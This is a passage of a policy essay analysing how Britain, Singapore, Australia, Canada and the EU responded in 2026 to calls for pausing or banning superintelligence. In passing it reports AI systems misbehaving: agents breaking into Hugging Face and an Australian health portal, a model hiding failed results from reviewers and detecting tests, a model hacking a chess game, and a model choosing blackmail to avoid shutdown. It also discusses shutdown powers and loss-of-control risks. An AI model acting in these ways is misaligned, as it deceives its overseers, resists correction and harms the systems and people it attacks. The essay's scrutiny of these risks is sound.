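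Lord Strasburger called a moratorium "our only hope", saying that even a 1% risk of catastrophe would be unthinkable in aviation. The Bishop of Hereford wanted one until developers could build wisdom and love into machines and shut them down safely, a condition even harder to certify than scientific consensus. Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee wanted verifiable commitments from every major AI-developing nation, and suggested starting the conversation in the Commonwealth. She and Hunt both cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said at Davos the week before that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined.

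The sceptics mostly accepted that superintelligence would be dangerous. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, called a moratorium "highly desirable" but saw no chance of one while Trump was president. She wanted researchers to be required to tell the government what they were working on. Lord Tarassenko talked to colleagues at AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for AI research, and then said a moratorium would be unenforceable. AISI tests models only because companies agree to it, so he asked ministers to consult on a law that would make testing compulsory. Lord Patel also thought moratoriums would fail and preferred to work with countries that had begun to regulate, such as South Korea and Australia.

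Lord Markham, another Conservative, feared that North Korea or al-Qaeda would reach superintelligence first if the West restricted its own development. He said that nuclear weapons had spread even though they need enormous, visible facilities, and that superintelligence would take fewer resources and be easier to hide. His point about resources is doubtful, because frontier training needs huge data centres full of scarce chips, which al-Qaeda does not have. He also argued against a "one-sided moratorium", although Hunt had asked for an international one. Tarassenko's objection is harder to answer, because a large state could conceal a training run inside an ordinary data centre, and none of the five supporters explained how inspectors would find it.

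Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government and never mentioned a moratorium. She said that existing regulators were best placed to understand the risks in their own sectors, and that she could not speculate about further legislation. She described AISI's work at length, saying it had tested more than 30 models, supported a £15 million fund for alignment research, and coordinated a ten-member network that develops methods for evaluating advanced AI. She also mentioned the £500 million the government was investing in British AI companies. She came closest to addressing Hunt's question when she said that Britain's resilience depends on "our being competitive in an AI-enabled world".

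This amounts to a refusal, but Hunt can't tell from it which of the objections persuaded the government. If ministers thought a moratorium unenforceable, they could have funded work on verification, but that work wouldn't have helped if they thought a moratorium harmful even when everyone complied.

### Liz Kendall and PauseAI

Liz Kendall, who had succeeded Kyle as technology secretary, did give a reason, saying that a pause would leave the technology "to be exploited by other nations to their advantage and our disadvantage". *UK Technology Secretary overlooks risks posed by AI*, by the campaign group PauseAI, quotes her and includes a response from the group's British director, Joseph Miller, who said that no serious advocate wants Britain to shut down its AI industry alone. PauseAI wants an international agreement to pause frontier systems until there is clear consensus that companies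 can build them safely, with exemptions for narrow tools such as medical diagnosis. Miller expected Britain to lead the effort, since it had hosted the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023.

Kendall's argument, like Trump's about competition, works against a pause that other countries ignore, but it doesn't address the general agreement PauseAI wants. She could have argued instead that such an agreement would never hold, but that would need evidence about verification. PauseAI's case also has a gap, because Miller does not say what Britain should do if the United States and China refuse to negotiate.

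In April 2026, Kendall and Jarvis warned business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (2026), that new models were becoming capable of finding weaknesses in computer systems, work that had previously required rare expertise. Kendall also worried that five companies control 70% of the world's AI computing power. To address these concerns, she wanted Britain to shape the technology by taking part in it.

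### September: no shutdown power

Andy Burnham, also of the Labour Party, became prime minister in July 2026, the same month that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In a letter on the UK Parliament website, one parliamentarian asked ministers whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient after that incident. The AI plans that the government set out in a written statement on 7 September (HCWS314) did not include a frontier AI bill.

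Two days later the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham in the Commons about a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its newest model from AISI. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security but said it could also be "the source of solutions", according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. Anthropic had given the model, Claude Mythos 5.1, only to vetted American organisations. If the report was right, it supports Tarassenko's complaint, because a testing body that depends on goodwill cannot test a model its maker withholds. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI was still working with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

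On the same day Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, wrote to Burnham and the heads of the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. He called for a treaty on "the regulated and safe development of superintelligence". Jones said he did not want a ban on innovation, so his proposal was weaker than Hunt's moratorium, but it came from someone who had recently been in government.

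Lord Clement-Jones proposed a step Britain could take by itself. His amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services from hackers, would let the state order the emergency shutdown of a malfunctioning AI model. He said that ministers had no clear legal power to do so. The government rejected the proposal on 11 September. A spokesperson said that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking a model in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing it elsewhere, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026).

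Britain cannot end AI development by itself, as the spokesperson said, but Clement-Jones had asked for a last resort in an emergency. If a rogue agent were running on servers in Slough and attacking hospitals, an order to the data centre would stop that copy, whatever happened in California. The bill already covers data centres, so the state would have somebody to give the order to. The power would be useless against a system running wholly abroad, and a badly drafted version might let an overcautious official switch off something that hospitals relied on. These are reasons to limit the power, and the government's statement did not address them. Officials said they were exploring "further targeted interventions".

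Within two weeks, Burnham had taken up the international half of what the campaigners wanted. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Politico report that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a global agreement on AI, and that Burnham was presenting the country as an honest broker. *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026) reports that he said governments should make the biggest decisions about AI, rather than technology companies.

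Narayan, by now attending Cabinet, was trying to calm the debate. On 23 September he wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but he did not commit to any of them (Narayan, 2026). A week later he said that there was too much "doomerism" about AI in Westminster and that the government had to find a middle way between it and "boomerism" (PoliticsHome, *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister*, 2026). He was echoing what Kyle had said in Munich, though Kyle had not warned against the optimists.

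### AISI's letter

On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that the world was at a "tipping point". He had a supporting letter from AISI. The institute's directors had signed it the day before, and the institute published it that afternoon at Burnham's request (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

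The main concern in the letter is recursive self-improvement, which AISI thinks "has come a lot closer in recent months". Like Anthropic in June, AISI fears that people will be less able to check new models as companies hand more of the work to AI. AISI believes, though it is "highly uncertain", that capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

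AISI is uncertain about that forecast but firmer about the present. It says that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence suggests they will be adequate for much more capable systems. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes an even plainer statement that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend.

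Some of the letter's evidence comes from the companies. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI estimated that its research agents' work in September was worth about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. Nobody has independently audited either figure, and both companies have an interest in seeming far ahead.

AISI's own tests are better evidence. According to Faisal, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results from reviewers and, in 85% of runs, suspected it was being tested. This is a problem for a testing body, because a model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently in ordinary use. AISI had also measured the length of cyber tasks that AI could complete on its own. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that AISI first found this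 length doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 it was doubling in under five.

Two days after the hearing, a test result suggested that AISI had been underestimating the pace of AI progress, at least in hacking. The institute had spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest taking 5 hours and 18 minutes and costing about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI tested a version without the safeguards that ordinary customers get. The result makes it harder to accuse the institute of exaggerating, though it is little evidence about whether AI can design its own successor.

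### The four guardrails and the Manchester Compact

Burnham wants countries to agree on four "guardrails", which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
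4. AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

He hopes that G20 leaders will adopt these as a "Manchester Compact" at their summit in the city on 27 and 28 November 2027. AISI is to publish proposals for international standards before the Miami summit this December, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries and to the developers. At home he set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also pointed to the recent Budget, which added £500 million to an earlier £200 million. The new money is for tests of frontier models, cyber defences that use AI, and the protection of public services such as schools and hospitals. The announcement gives no separate figure for testing. AISI already gets about eight times the roughly $10 million a year that its American counterpart receives, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns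 the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), an Associated Press report.

The second and third guardrails would become monitoring and reporting duties if governments made them binding. The first, that "AI does what we want", could be much stronger. AISI told Burnham that nobody knows how to make a model reliably do what its developers intend. If the first guardrail were a legal requirement, no current frontier model would clearly meet it, and governments would have to decide whether to stop companies from building the next ones. Burnham did not draw that conclusion, or say who would "step in" or with what authority.

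Burnham asked for neither a pause nor a stop power. On the same day Amodei, whom Burnham had telephoned that weekend, published his outline for an American law that would include a stop power. Hours later Sam Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman wrote that there should be "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", according to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*. The heads of two companies that Burnham wants to restrain were asking for firmer limits than he was. It is a bit odd that he hasn't adopted their limits, since doing so would do him little political harm.

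Burnham also declined to promise an AI bill. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that, when asked about one, he indicated that common international principles should come first. Ten days earlier, the government had responded to a call for comprehensive AI legislation from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights by emphasising the role of existing regulators. Baroness Lloyd had said much the same in January.

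The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will fill part of the gap by requiring essential services, data centres and IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. But these duties fall mainly on organisations that are attacked, so a developer whose model escaped during an internal test might not have to report it. Burnham accepted that the bill does not fully address the problems of AI.

There is a reasonable case for putting the international agreement first, because developers can follow one common standard more easily than twenty national ones. A strict British law could also lead more companies to withhold models from AISI, as Anthropic apparently did with one model even without such a law. But the summit is a year away, and Burnham himself said the world could not wait for it. Meanwhile, Parliament could give AISI a legal right to test any model on sale in Britain, as Tarassenko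 suggested. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactics, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. Britain could also more easily ask the G20 for incident reporting if British law already required it of developers.

### Why the government changed its tone

The most obvious explanation for Britain's change of position is the cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions. The attack forced some of the department's services offline in late November. Burnham said its speed and nature showed that AI tools had been used, and that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) notes that he gave no breakdown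 of those reports and that investigators had not established who was responsible for the attack.

But Burnham had been planning a G20 agreement since September, two months before the attack, so the attack cannot explain his decision to seek one. It probably explains some of the urgency of his language on 30 November, and it certainly explains why he ordered a review of departments' cyber defences.

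The timing also makes it less likely that the AISI letter was the original cause of Burnham's policy. AISI had already warned in December 2025 that unintended behaviour could lead to "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control", and Hunt read the warning to the Lords in January without much effect. AISI's newer results were more alarming, and its staff may well have briefed Burnham privately in the summer. But the letter, signed the day before the hearing, gave him public support for a policy he already had.

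The change of prime minister mattered because Burnham was willing to be persuaded. He had never told the public that a pause would help Britain's rivals, so he could change course without contradicting himself. He did not arrive in office worried about superintelligence, and a week into the job he posted a video asking whether AI could build a train. He has admitted that others had to persuade him to give AI its own minister in the Cabinet, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting.

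By January more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties supported a campaign by ControlAI, a group that wants to ban superintelligence, and by September Burnham was facing questions from the Liberal Democrats, select committees and members of his own party. The government kept refusing parliamentarians' requests for an AI bill and a shutdown power, but it began to act on their request for diplomacy. Parliamentary pressure may therefore have influenced the timing of the compact proposal more than its content. Britain was due to take the G20 presidency anyway and needed a theme for it, and an international compact would cost British companies nothing for at least a year.

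Burnham announced his G20 plan after that summer's break-in at Hugging Face, and only a couple of weeks after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone and Amodei published his first essay on pacing. These events seem the most likely trigger for the plan, although the only evidence is that they came first. They did not lead the government to accept a shutdown power, which it refused two days after Coxon's warning was in the news.

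### Who would have to agree

Britain last chaired the G20 in 2009, when Gordon Brown brought the rich countries together to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crash. According to enikos.gr, Burnham hopes to do the same for AI. It helped Brown that the crash had already happened and that the United States wanted an agreement. Trump, by contrast, posted in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

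The G20 works by consensus, so the United States or China could block the compact. Both might accept a vague one. "Humans must always retain control" is close to what Xi said in Shenzhen, and the White House accord already asks American companies to hire outside evaluators. Agreement would be harder on details, such as whether an evaluator reports to a government or only to the company, or whether a Chinese developer has to let in British experts.

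A senior figure familiar with the British discussions told Politico that the plan might need something like a "coalition of the willing", in which the countries that want an agreement go ahead without the rest. Another thought that success would be a huge victory for the middle powers. Britain has not joined every such effort, and did not sign Finland and Norway's statement on AI at its launch. A coalition could share AISI's tests and refuse to buy models that fail them, but it could not make American or Chinese companies stop training.

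Politico's sources expect Burnham to begin private talks rather than make any substantial move when he takes over the presidency from Trump in Miami. If those talks follow the four guardrails as published, they will not cover the moratorium that Hunt asked about in January.

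## Singapore, Australia, Canada and the European Union: oversight without a pause

Singapore, Australia, Canada and the European Union take roughly the same position as Burnham's government: they want to oversee frontier AI without halting it. None of the four hosts a company that competes with OpenAI or Anthropic for the lead. The best argument for their position is that a government that can't stop the leading developers can still find out what their models do, keep unreliable ones out of hospitals and power stations, and prepare for attacks. This work is useful whether or not the great powers ever agree to a pause, and a pause would require it, because someone would have to check whether a model had crossed the agreed line. But it doesn't slow the developers down. If capabilities advance faster than testers can follow, as AISI fears, these governments will be well informed but still unable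 to do much.

### Singapore

Josephine Teo, who heads Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), gave the government's fullest answer on 6 October 2026, in a written reply to MPs' questions about rogue AI agents. She said the government neither dismisses "catastrophic or even extinction-level" risks nor assumes that they will materialise, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*. It will monitor the evidence, learn to understand advanced systems, and work with other countries on severe risks as the evidence develops. Teo does not appear to have said publicly whether she would support a pause. Her answer does not rule one out, but she did not describe the evidence that would persuade her.

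Her ministry had been just as cautious in February, when an MP asked whether sentient AI might develop inside the country's networks. MDDI (2026) replied that there was no evidence of sentience in today's systems and that any significant advance in AI capabilities "would be a global development". In the meantime, it would concentrate on practical safeguards such as access restrictions, monitoring and human oversight. Singapore has since kept to this approach, leaving other countries' companies to decide how capable AI becomes and protecting its own systems from the result.

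In October Teo said that the government was studying stronger safeguards for essential services and other high-risk uses. According to CNA, these could include harder tests, evidence that outsiders can verify, stricter limits on how AI is deployed, and closer supervision by regulators. The safeguards would restrict organisations that use AI, so they would affect a developer in California only if it wanted to sell to one of those organisations, such as a Singaporean power company. The public service already decides which systems and data an AI agent can access, and what it may do there, before deploying it.

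On 2 October Teo called developers' safeguards "important, but insufficient", partly because malicious users can turn to models that anyone can download and run, as CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable* reports. Even supporters of a pause therefore have good reason to build defences, because halting new training would not recall the models that people have already downloaded.

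Teo came closest to discussing the speed of development in a LinkedIn post on 17 September, days after Amodei's first essay. She compared AI to civil aviation, in which thousands of standards cover everything from aircraft manufacture to airspace management, according to The Straits Times' *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*. She wrote that AI will eventually need similar standards, and that the research and testing will take time. But aviation regulators do not let an airline carry passengers in an uncertified aircraft while they work out the standards. Teo takes the pace of AI as given and wants safeguards to "keep pace" with it, whereas Amodei wants developers to slow down until the safeguards are ready.

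Singapore asks frontier developers for information and access to their models but doesn't require either. Teo argued that access to a model doesn't give a complete picture of its risks, and that a rigid requirement might lead companies to share less. The first reason is weak, because an incomplete picture is better than none and a law could also require documents. The second is stronger for a small country, which a developer could leave out of a launch. But Anthropic reportedly withheld a model from Britain's AISI even though Britain had no such requirement either, so companies may stop cooperating even when cooperation is voluntary.

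The next day, Parliament took up another MP's question, about whether developers must promptly notify the authorities of cyber incidents. Tan Kiat How, Teo's deputy, said the onus was on Singapore and its organisations to take precautions, according to The Straits Times' *No report of rogue AI agents attacking S’pore government agencies*. CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* quotes him as saying he would "welcome" it if developers took responsibility for harm their systems had caused and fixed it quickly. The government is reviewing whether it needs further reporting arrangements. For now, if an American company's agent breaks into a Singaporean hospital, the government may not find out until the hospital notices.

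Singapore is more ambitious in research diplomacy. Its media and technology regulator organises an annual meeting of AI safety scientists, who set out research priorities in a document called the Singapore Consensus. The 2026 meeting took place on 18 and 19 May. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists a steering committee that includes Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of Berkeley, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab. Other members include Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 and 2025 appeals, and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body. Few other committees can bring all of these people together while Washington and Beijing disagree even on what to call the technology. However, the members speak only for themselves, and the research priorities are not binding.

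### Australia

Andrew Charlton, Australia's assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy, told a safety conference in Sydney in mid-2026 that "the point of AI safety is not to slow the future down". He published the full speech in *AI Safety Forum*. Nobody had asked him for a pause, so the speech is only indirect evidence of how the government would answer such a request.

Charlton's main argument is that safety and innovation support each other. Australians don't trust AI much, and he thinks this threatens the country's success with AI more than any shortage of talent, capital or energy. In his view, people will use AI more if it harms them less. This is convincing for a medical device or a children's chatbot, where customers can see the failures and go elsewhere, but less so for frontier development, where a company that spends an extra six months on testing may lose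 its customers to a rival. Employees of the leading labs give this reason for not slowing down alone.

Charlton gave two examples of the dangers. In one, a model that was losing at chess hacked the files that stored the positions of the pieces. In the other, a simulation, a model chose blackmail in 96% of trials to avoid being shut down. He took comfort that researchers had caught such behaviour in testing, before it could appear in the real world, but it may already have appeared there by then. In September Australia announced that an OpenAI agent had broken into its government health data portal in June and gained access to non-public files, according to The Straits Times' report on Tan.

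Australia's main contribution is its new AI Safety Institute, which tests models, advises regulators and helps to shape international rules. It began testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month. In May Australia signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes to share testing methods, expertise and information about risks, so it does not have to repeat several years of British work. One of the Australian institute's first projects is about what can go wrong when many agents interact, even if each behaves properly. After the attack on Hugging Face, this looks like a good choice. The national science agency, CSIRO, leads another project, with help from British partners, on how people can supervise highly capable systems.

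The institute is not a regulator. Charlton wants existing regulators, such as those for medicines and workplace safety, to handle AI in their own fields, with new powers where needed. But his speech also included a much stricter rule, that Australia should not let unaligned systems into its critical infrastructure. Like Teo, he compared AI to aircraft. If AISI's letter to Burnham is right, no developer can yet show that its model is aligned, so a government that applied Charlton's rule strictly would keep every current frontier model out of the power grid and the welfare system. Developers could keep training models, but they would lose some important customers until they could show that their models were aligned.

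### Canada

At a parliamentary committee in early 2026, Luc Thériault of the Bloc Québécois asked Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, whether he recommended pausing the development of generative and artificial general intelligence. Thériault also asked whether Solomon would work with other countries on a structure to prevent "us from being overtaken in the race for artificial superintelligence". The chair said that he almost needed a one-word answer. Solomon replied that the government had invested $50 million in its AI safety institute, which works with Yoshua Bengio, and that safety was "top of mind", according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #26 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*.

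The example was awkward because Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on modern AI, is among the most prominent supporters of a pause, and Thériault had just named him as one. Solomon had been more forthcoming earlier in the exchange, when he said that the government should be neither a cheerleader nor a doomsayer. He also said that there was not much consensus among experts, since Rich Sutton, who runs the national AI institute in Alberta, disagrees with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Thériault answered that the experts disagree only about how many bullets are in the chamber in a game of Russian roulette. This was unfair to Sutton, but Thériault was right that disagreement about when a danger will arrive is a poor reason to delay preparing for it.

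Many other legislators have since asked for more. ControlAI, which also campaigns in Britain, published a statement calling on Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence. Its signatories include seven senators, four Conservative MPs, and a Bloc MP who signed on behalf of his party's members. Three Liberals also signed, including the former cabinet ministers Jonathan Wilkinson and Steven Guilbeault. The government does not appear to have replied to the statement, so Solomon's answers to similar questions are the best guide to its position.

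Solomon's answers became more favourable to regulation in September, but no more direct. After Coxon's resignation, he said that the dangers had both regulatory and technical solutions and pointed to his privacy legislation, according to Karadeglija's *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears* (2026). A week later he called the growing appetite for regulation a "good thing", but when asked whether AI posed an existential risk, he said only that "we take all the risks seriously", according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026).

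On 10 November a reporter asked Solomon whether Canada should slow its adoption of AI. He said that "what's happening at the frontier" was a real concern and that Canada had both a domestic and an international response (Jäger, 2026, *Minister shares concerns about 'frontier of AI'*). The domestic response consists mainly of the safety institute, a planned digital regulator, and a bill that would give people a right to have their data deleted and deepfakes of them taken down. These measures are worthwhile, but the deepfake provisions don't address the risk of a company losing control of a model during training.

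A broader law would be politically difficult. The Liberals failed to pass one in the last Parliament, and Solomon has suggested that he won't revive it in full. His advisers were divided in February, with industry groups wanting light regulation and academics wanting immediate legislation (Hemmadi, 2026, *Canada’s AI task force is split*).

Solomon and Prime Minister Mark Carney have proposed an international Technology Stability Board. They modelled it on the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009 after the banking crisis and which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. Countries would use the new board to cooperate on testing, incident reporting and the release of models. In September Solomon said it would evaluate models before release to make sure they are aligned, and he discussed it with his G7 counterparts, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set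 up AI safety organization*.

If the board could hold back a model that failed its tests, it would be the nearest thing to a pause that any of these four governments has proposed. But the Financial Stability Board, on which it is based, only monitors and recommends. It has influence because its members include central banks and regulators that can give banks orders. An AI equivalent would need an American member with similar authority over OpenAI, and Trump's June order expressly disclaimed that authority. Carney knows the original's powers and limits better than almost anyone, but he hasn't explained how he would get around this.

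Canada has also joined Germany in promising up to $300 million to LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, according to CityNews, although Jäger later put the two countries' investment at $150 million. LawZero wants to build a different kind of AI, which it calls Scientist AI, designed to be incapable of going rogue. Solomon's reasoning is that "to solve the alignment problem, you've got to build better AI". Bengio may succeed, which could give governments a safe alternative to offer. But the funding is tiny compared with what the leading companies spend, and Canada has no plan for what to do if they reach superintelligence first.

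### The European Union

On 14 September, two days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, journalists in Brussels asked the European Commission's technology spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, about calls to slow the development of frontier models. He replied that the EU supports innovation and welcomes AI services that comply fully with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, according to Ekonomist's *AB güvenlik standartlarından taviz vermiyor*. The Jerusalem Post's *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms* reports that companies must prove their services are safe for citizens before operating in the bloc.

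On this view, governments should regulate safety rather than speed. A developer could release a model in Europe every week if it could show that each one was safe, and working slowly would not exempt it from that requirement. The position is coherent, and stricter than anything Singapore, Australia or Canada requires. However, it mainly covers what companies offer to Europeans. An American developer could use a dangerous model internally to build its successor without offering anything to European customers, and Amodei and AISI worry most about that stage.

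The Commission had used the same argument in May, when Pope Leo XIV urged all governments to impose stricter limits on the development and use of AI. Regnier replied that Europe already had an effective legal framework, and gave apps that undress people in photographs as an example of what it prevents (Dell'Omodarme, 2026, *The EU responds to the Pope's call on AI*). But the Pope had asked for more than this, and the EU had just agreed to postpone its stricter rules for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027, which weakened that reply.

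Still, the Commission can demand things that Teo only asks for. Its AI Office, which enforces the rules for frontier models, gained its full powers in August. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, had said beforehand that answering information requests and, where necessary, giving access to models would then become mandatory, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. About 40 of the office's staff work on safety, and by mid-September it had sent its first information requests. Regnier added that the EU's cybersecurity agency had access to most of the latest models and was testing them. At least some of that access was voluntary, since Anthropic had offered the agency its Mythos model in the spring, so it is too early to say whether compulsion works better than Singapore's voluntary approach.

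Virkkunen also wants a common European system for deciding who gets access to advanced models for cybersecurity work, and on what terms. She says in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that the Commission is to open a secure platform for testing models' cyber abilities by the end of 2026.

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, went further than Regnier. On 16 September she told the European Parliament that the EU would bring AI labs together to discuss how public authorities could help them pace frontier development, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*. The headline slightly overstates her position, because she offered to support "ongoing industry efforts", which would leave companies to decide whether to slow down and by how much. She also proposed working with Canada,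 Britain and others on verification and early warning. Two days before her speech, Regnier had not known of any contact with Anthropic about its plan.

She does not speak for every member state. On the same day, Roland Lescure, the French finance minister, said the calls for a slowdown came from "those at the top of the class", who wanted everyone behind them to slow down too so they could stay in first place. The Commission would find it hard to turn her offer into European policy over French objections.

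### Why they stop short of a pause

The reason that seems most obvious, lack of jurisdiction, applies only to countries without frontier developers. Some members of the European Parliament doubted von der Leyen's plan because most of the leading companies are based elsewhere, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). Singapore's remark about a "global development" rests on the same fact. Lack of jurisdiction is a good reason not to pass a national moratorium, which would have nothing to stop. But a small country can support a treaty on nuclear weapons without having any, so the other reasons have to explain why a government would decline to call for an international moratorium.

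Fear of losing access is also peculiar to these countries, and it grew much stronger in June, when an American order barred foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Commission said that such measures should not discriminate against partners and allies, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Regnier called the episode another example of why Europe must strengthen its technological sovereignty, according to Insider.gr's *Κομισιόν*.

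In Singapore, the MP Kenneth Tiong asked how the government would secure access to frontier models if the United States imposed further restrictions, and how large a lag behind the frontier was acceptable. In July MDDI (2026) answered that frontier models help with specific tasks, such as advanced research and cybersecurity, but that these tasks are a small share of demand and capable models are already available for most purposes. It said Singapore would be realistic about geopolitics and use several providers.

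This answer weakens a common objection to a pause. If most of Singapore's companies and agencies can do what they need with existing models, a halt to the training of more capable ones would do them little harm in the short run. A pause on training would also leave current models in service, which the June order did not. These governments do have reason to fear a decision in Washington that cuts off foreigners but not Americans, and an international agreement might protect them from that. Cybersecurity is the exception, because defenders who stop improving become more vulnerable if attackers don't stop too.

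The economic reasons are partly the same as Trump's. Virkkunen wants Europe to move faster on AI without weakening its rules, according to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026). Solomon told Nichols (2026), in *Q&A*, that he considers AI a foundational technology and wants Canada to have sovereign alternatives to foreign services. But only a country that is behind can make Lescure's complaint. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, made a similar one when he called Amodei's request for an antitrust exemption a red flag and accused a few Silicon Valley companies of trying to pull the ladder up behind them.

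Lescure and Gomez would be right about a slowdown that applied equally to everyone, because it would preserve the current ranking. A limit on only the most capable models would instead hold back OpenAI and Anthropic while Cohere and its European counterparts caught up to the limit. France might do rather well under such a pause if it accepted never taking the lead.

These governments draw different conclusions from uncertain evidence, which British ministers also relied on in January. Teo wants to develop international measures as the evidence comes in. Charlton thinks governments must respond to risks that they "cannot yet fully evidence", since it may be too late to act by the time the proof is undeniable. Advocates of a pause make the same argument, and they would ask why it justifies a testing institute but not a delay. A reasonable reply is that a testing institute is cheap, while a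 mistaken pause could be very expensive. That reply depends on how likely catastrophe is, and neither minister has offered an estimate. Gomez would say they were wise not to, since he regards such figures as guesses presented as mathematics.

All four governments also prefer international action, as Burnham does. Although this preference postpones a decision, a country with no frontier developer could affect a training run in Texas or Shanghai only through an international agreement. None of the four has said what should happen to a model that fails an international test, which makes the preference harder to believe. Singapore has backed a call by more than 20 world leaders for stronger safeguards on frontier AI, von der Leyen has promised the labs a discussion, and in November Solomon was still describing the Technology Stability Board as a proposal.

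## The case for governments to stop superintelligence by agreement

Campaigners for an international ban on superintelligence say governments should forbid anyone to build a system that nobody can show to be safe. Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former British defence secretary, argues for a ban in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI. He argues that a nuclear weapon is only an instrument, whereas a superintelligence could improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down. If people lost control of one, they might never get it back, but governments could lift a ban that turned out to be unnecessary.

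The argument holds even if catastrophe is fairly unlikely. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, thinks there is a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. At that level of risk, almost any delay seems worthwhile. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million would care more about the medicines that a ban would delay. Much of the disagreement about a ban is therefore about how likely catastrophe is.

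Browne next argues that nobody knows how to make such a system safe. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some scientists worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. No one has a comparable calculation for superintelligence, and AISI's directors could not give Burnham that reassurance in November. Geoffrey Irving, who was AISI's chief scientist until recently, has said that the best plan is not to build superintelligence yet. Browne's claim that no technical means of control is in sight goes further than this evidence, since Amodei, among others, believes that safe development is possible. But a ban that lasts until scientists agree on safety can be justified by the weaker claim that they don't agree now.

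Competition keeps companies from stopping on their own, and in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt sees no sign that this will change. Only states can inspect, fine or imprison any developer in their territory, and only they can make treaties with each other.

Browne argues that rival states have a reason to agree, because a technology that nobody can control would strip all of them of their sovereignty, whoever built it. If he is right, racing makes no sense even for the state that wins. But leaders would have to believe him, and Trump, who says that "whoever wins SI wins", evidently expects the winner to control what it has built. A leader who sees a reasonable chance of control may prefer to race. Advocates therefore have to persuade Washington and Beijing that the winner is unlikely to control the technology before they can get far with a treaty.

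### Bans, pauses, statutes and treaties

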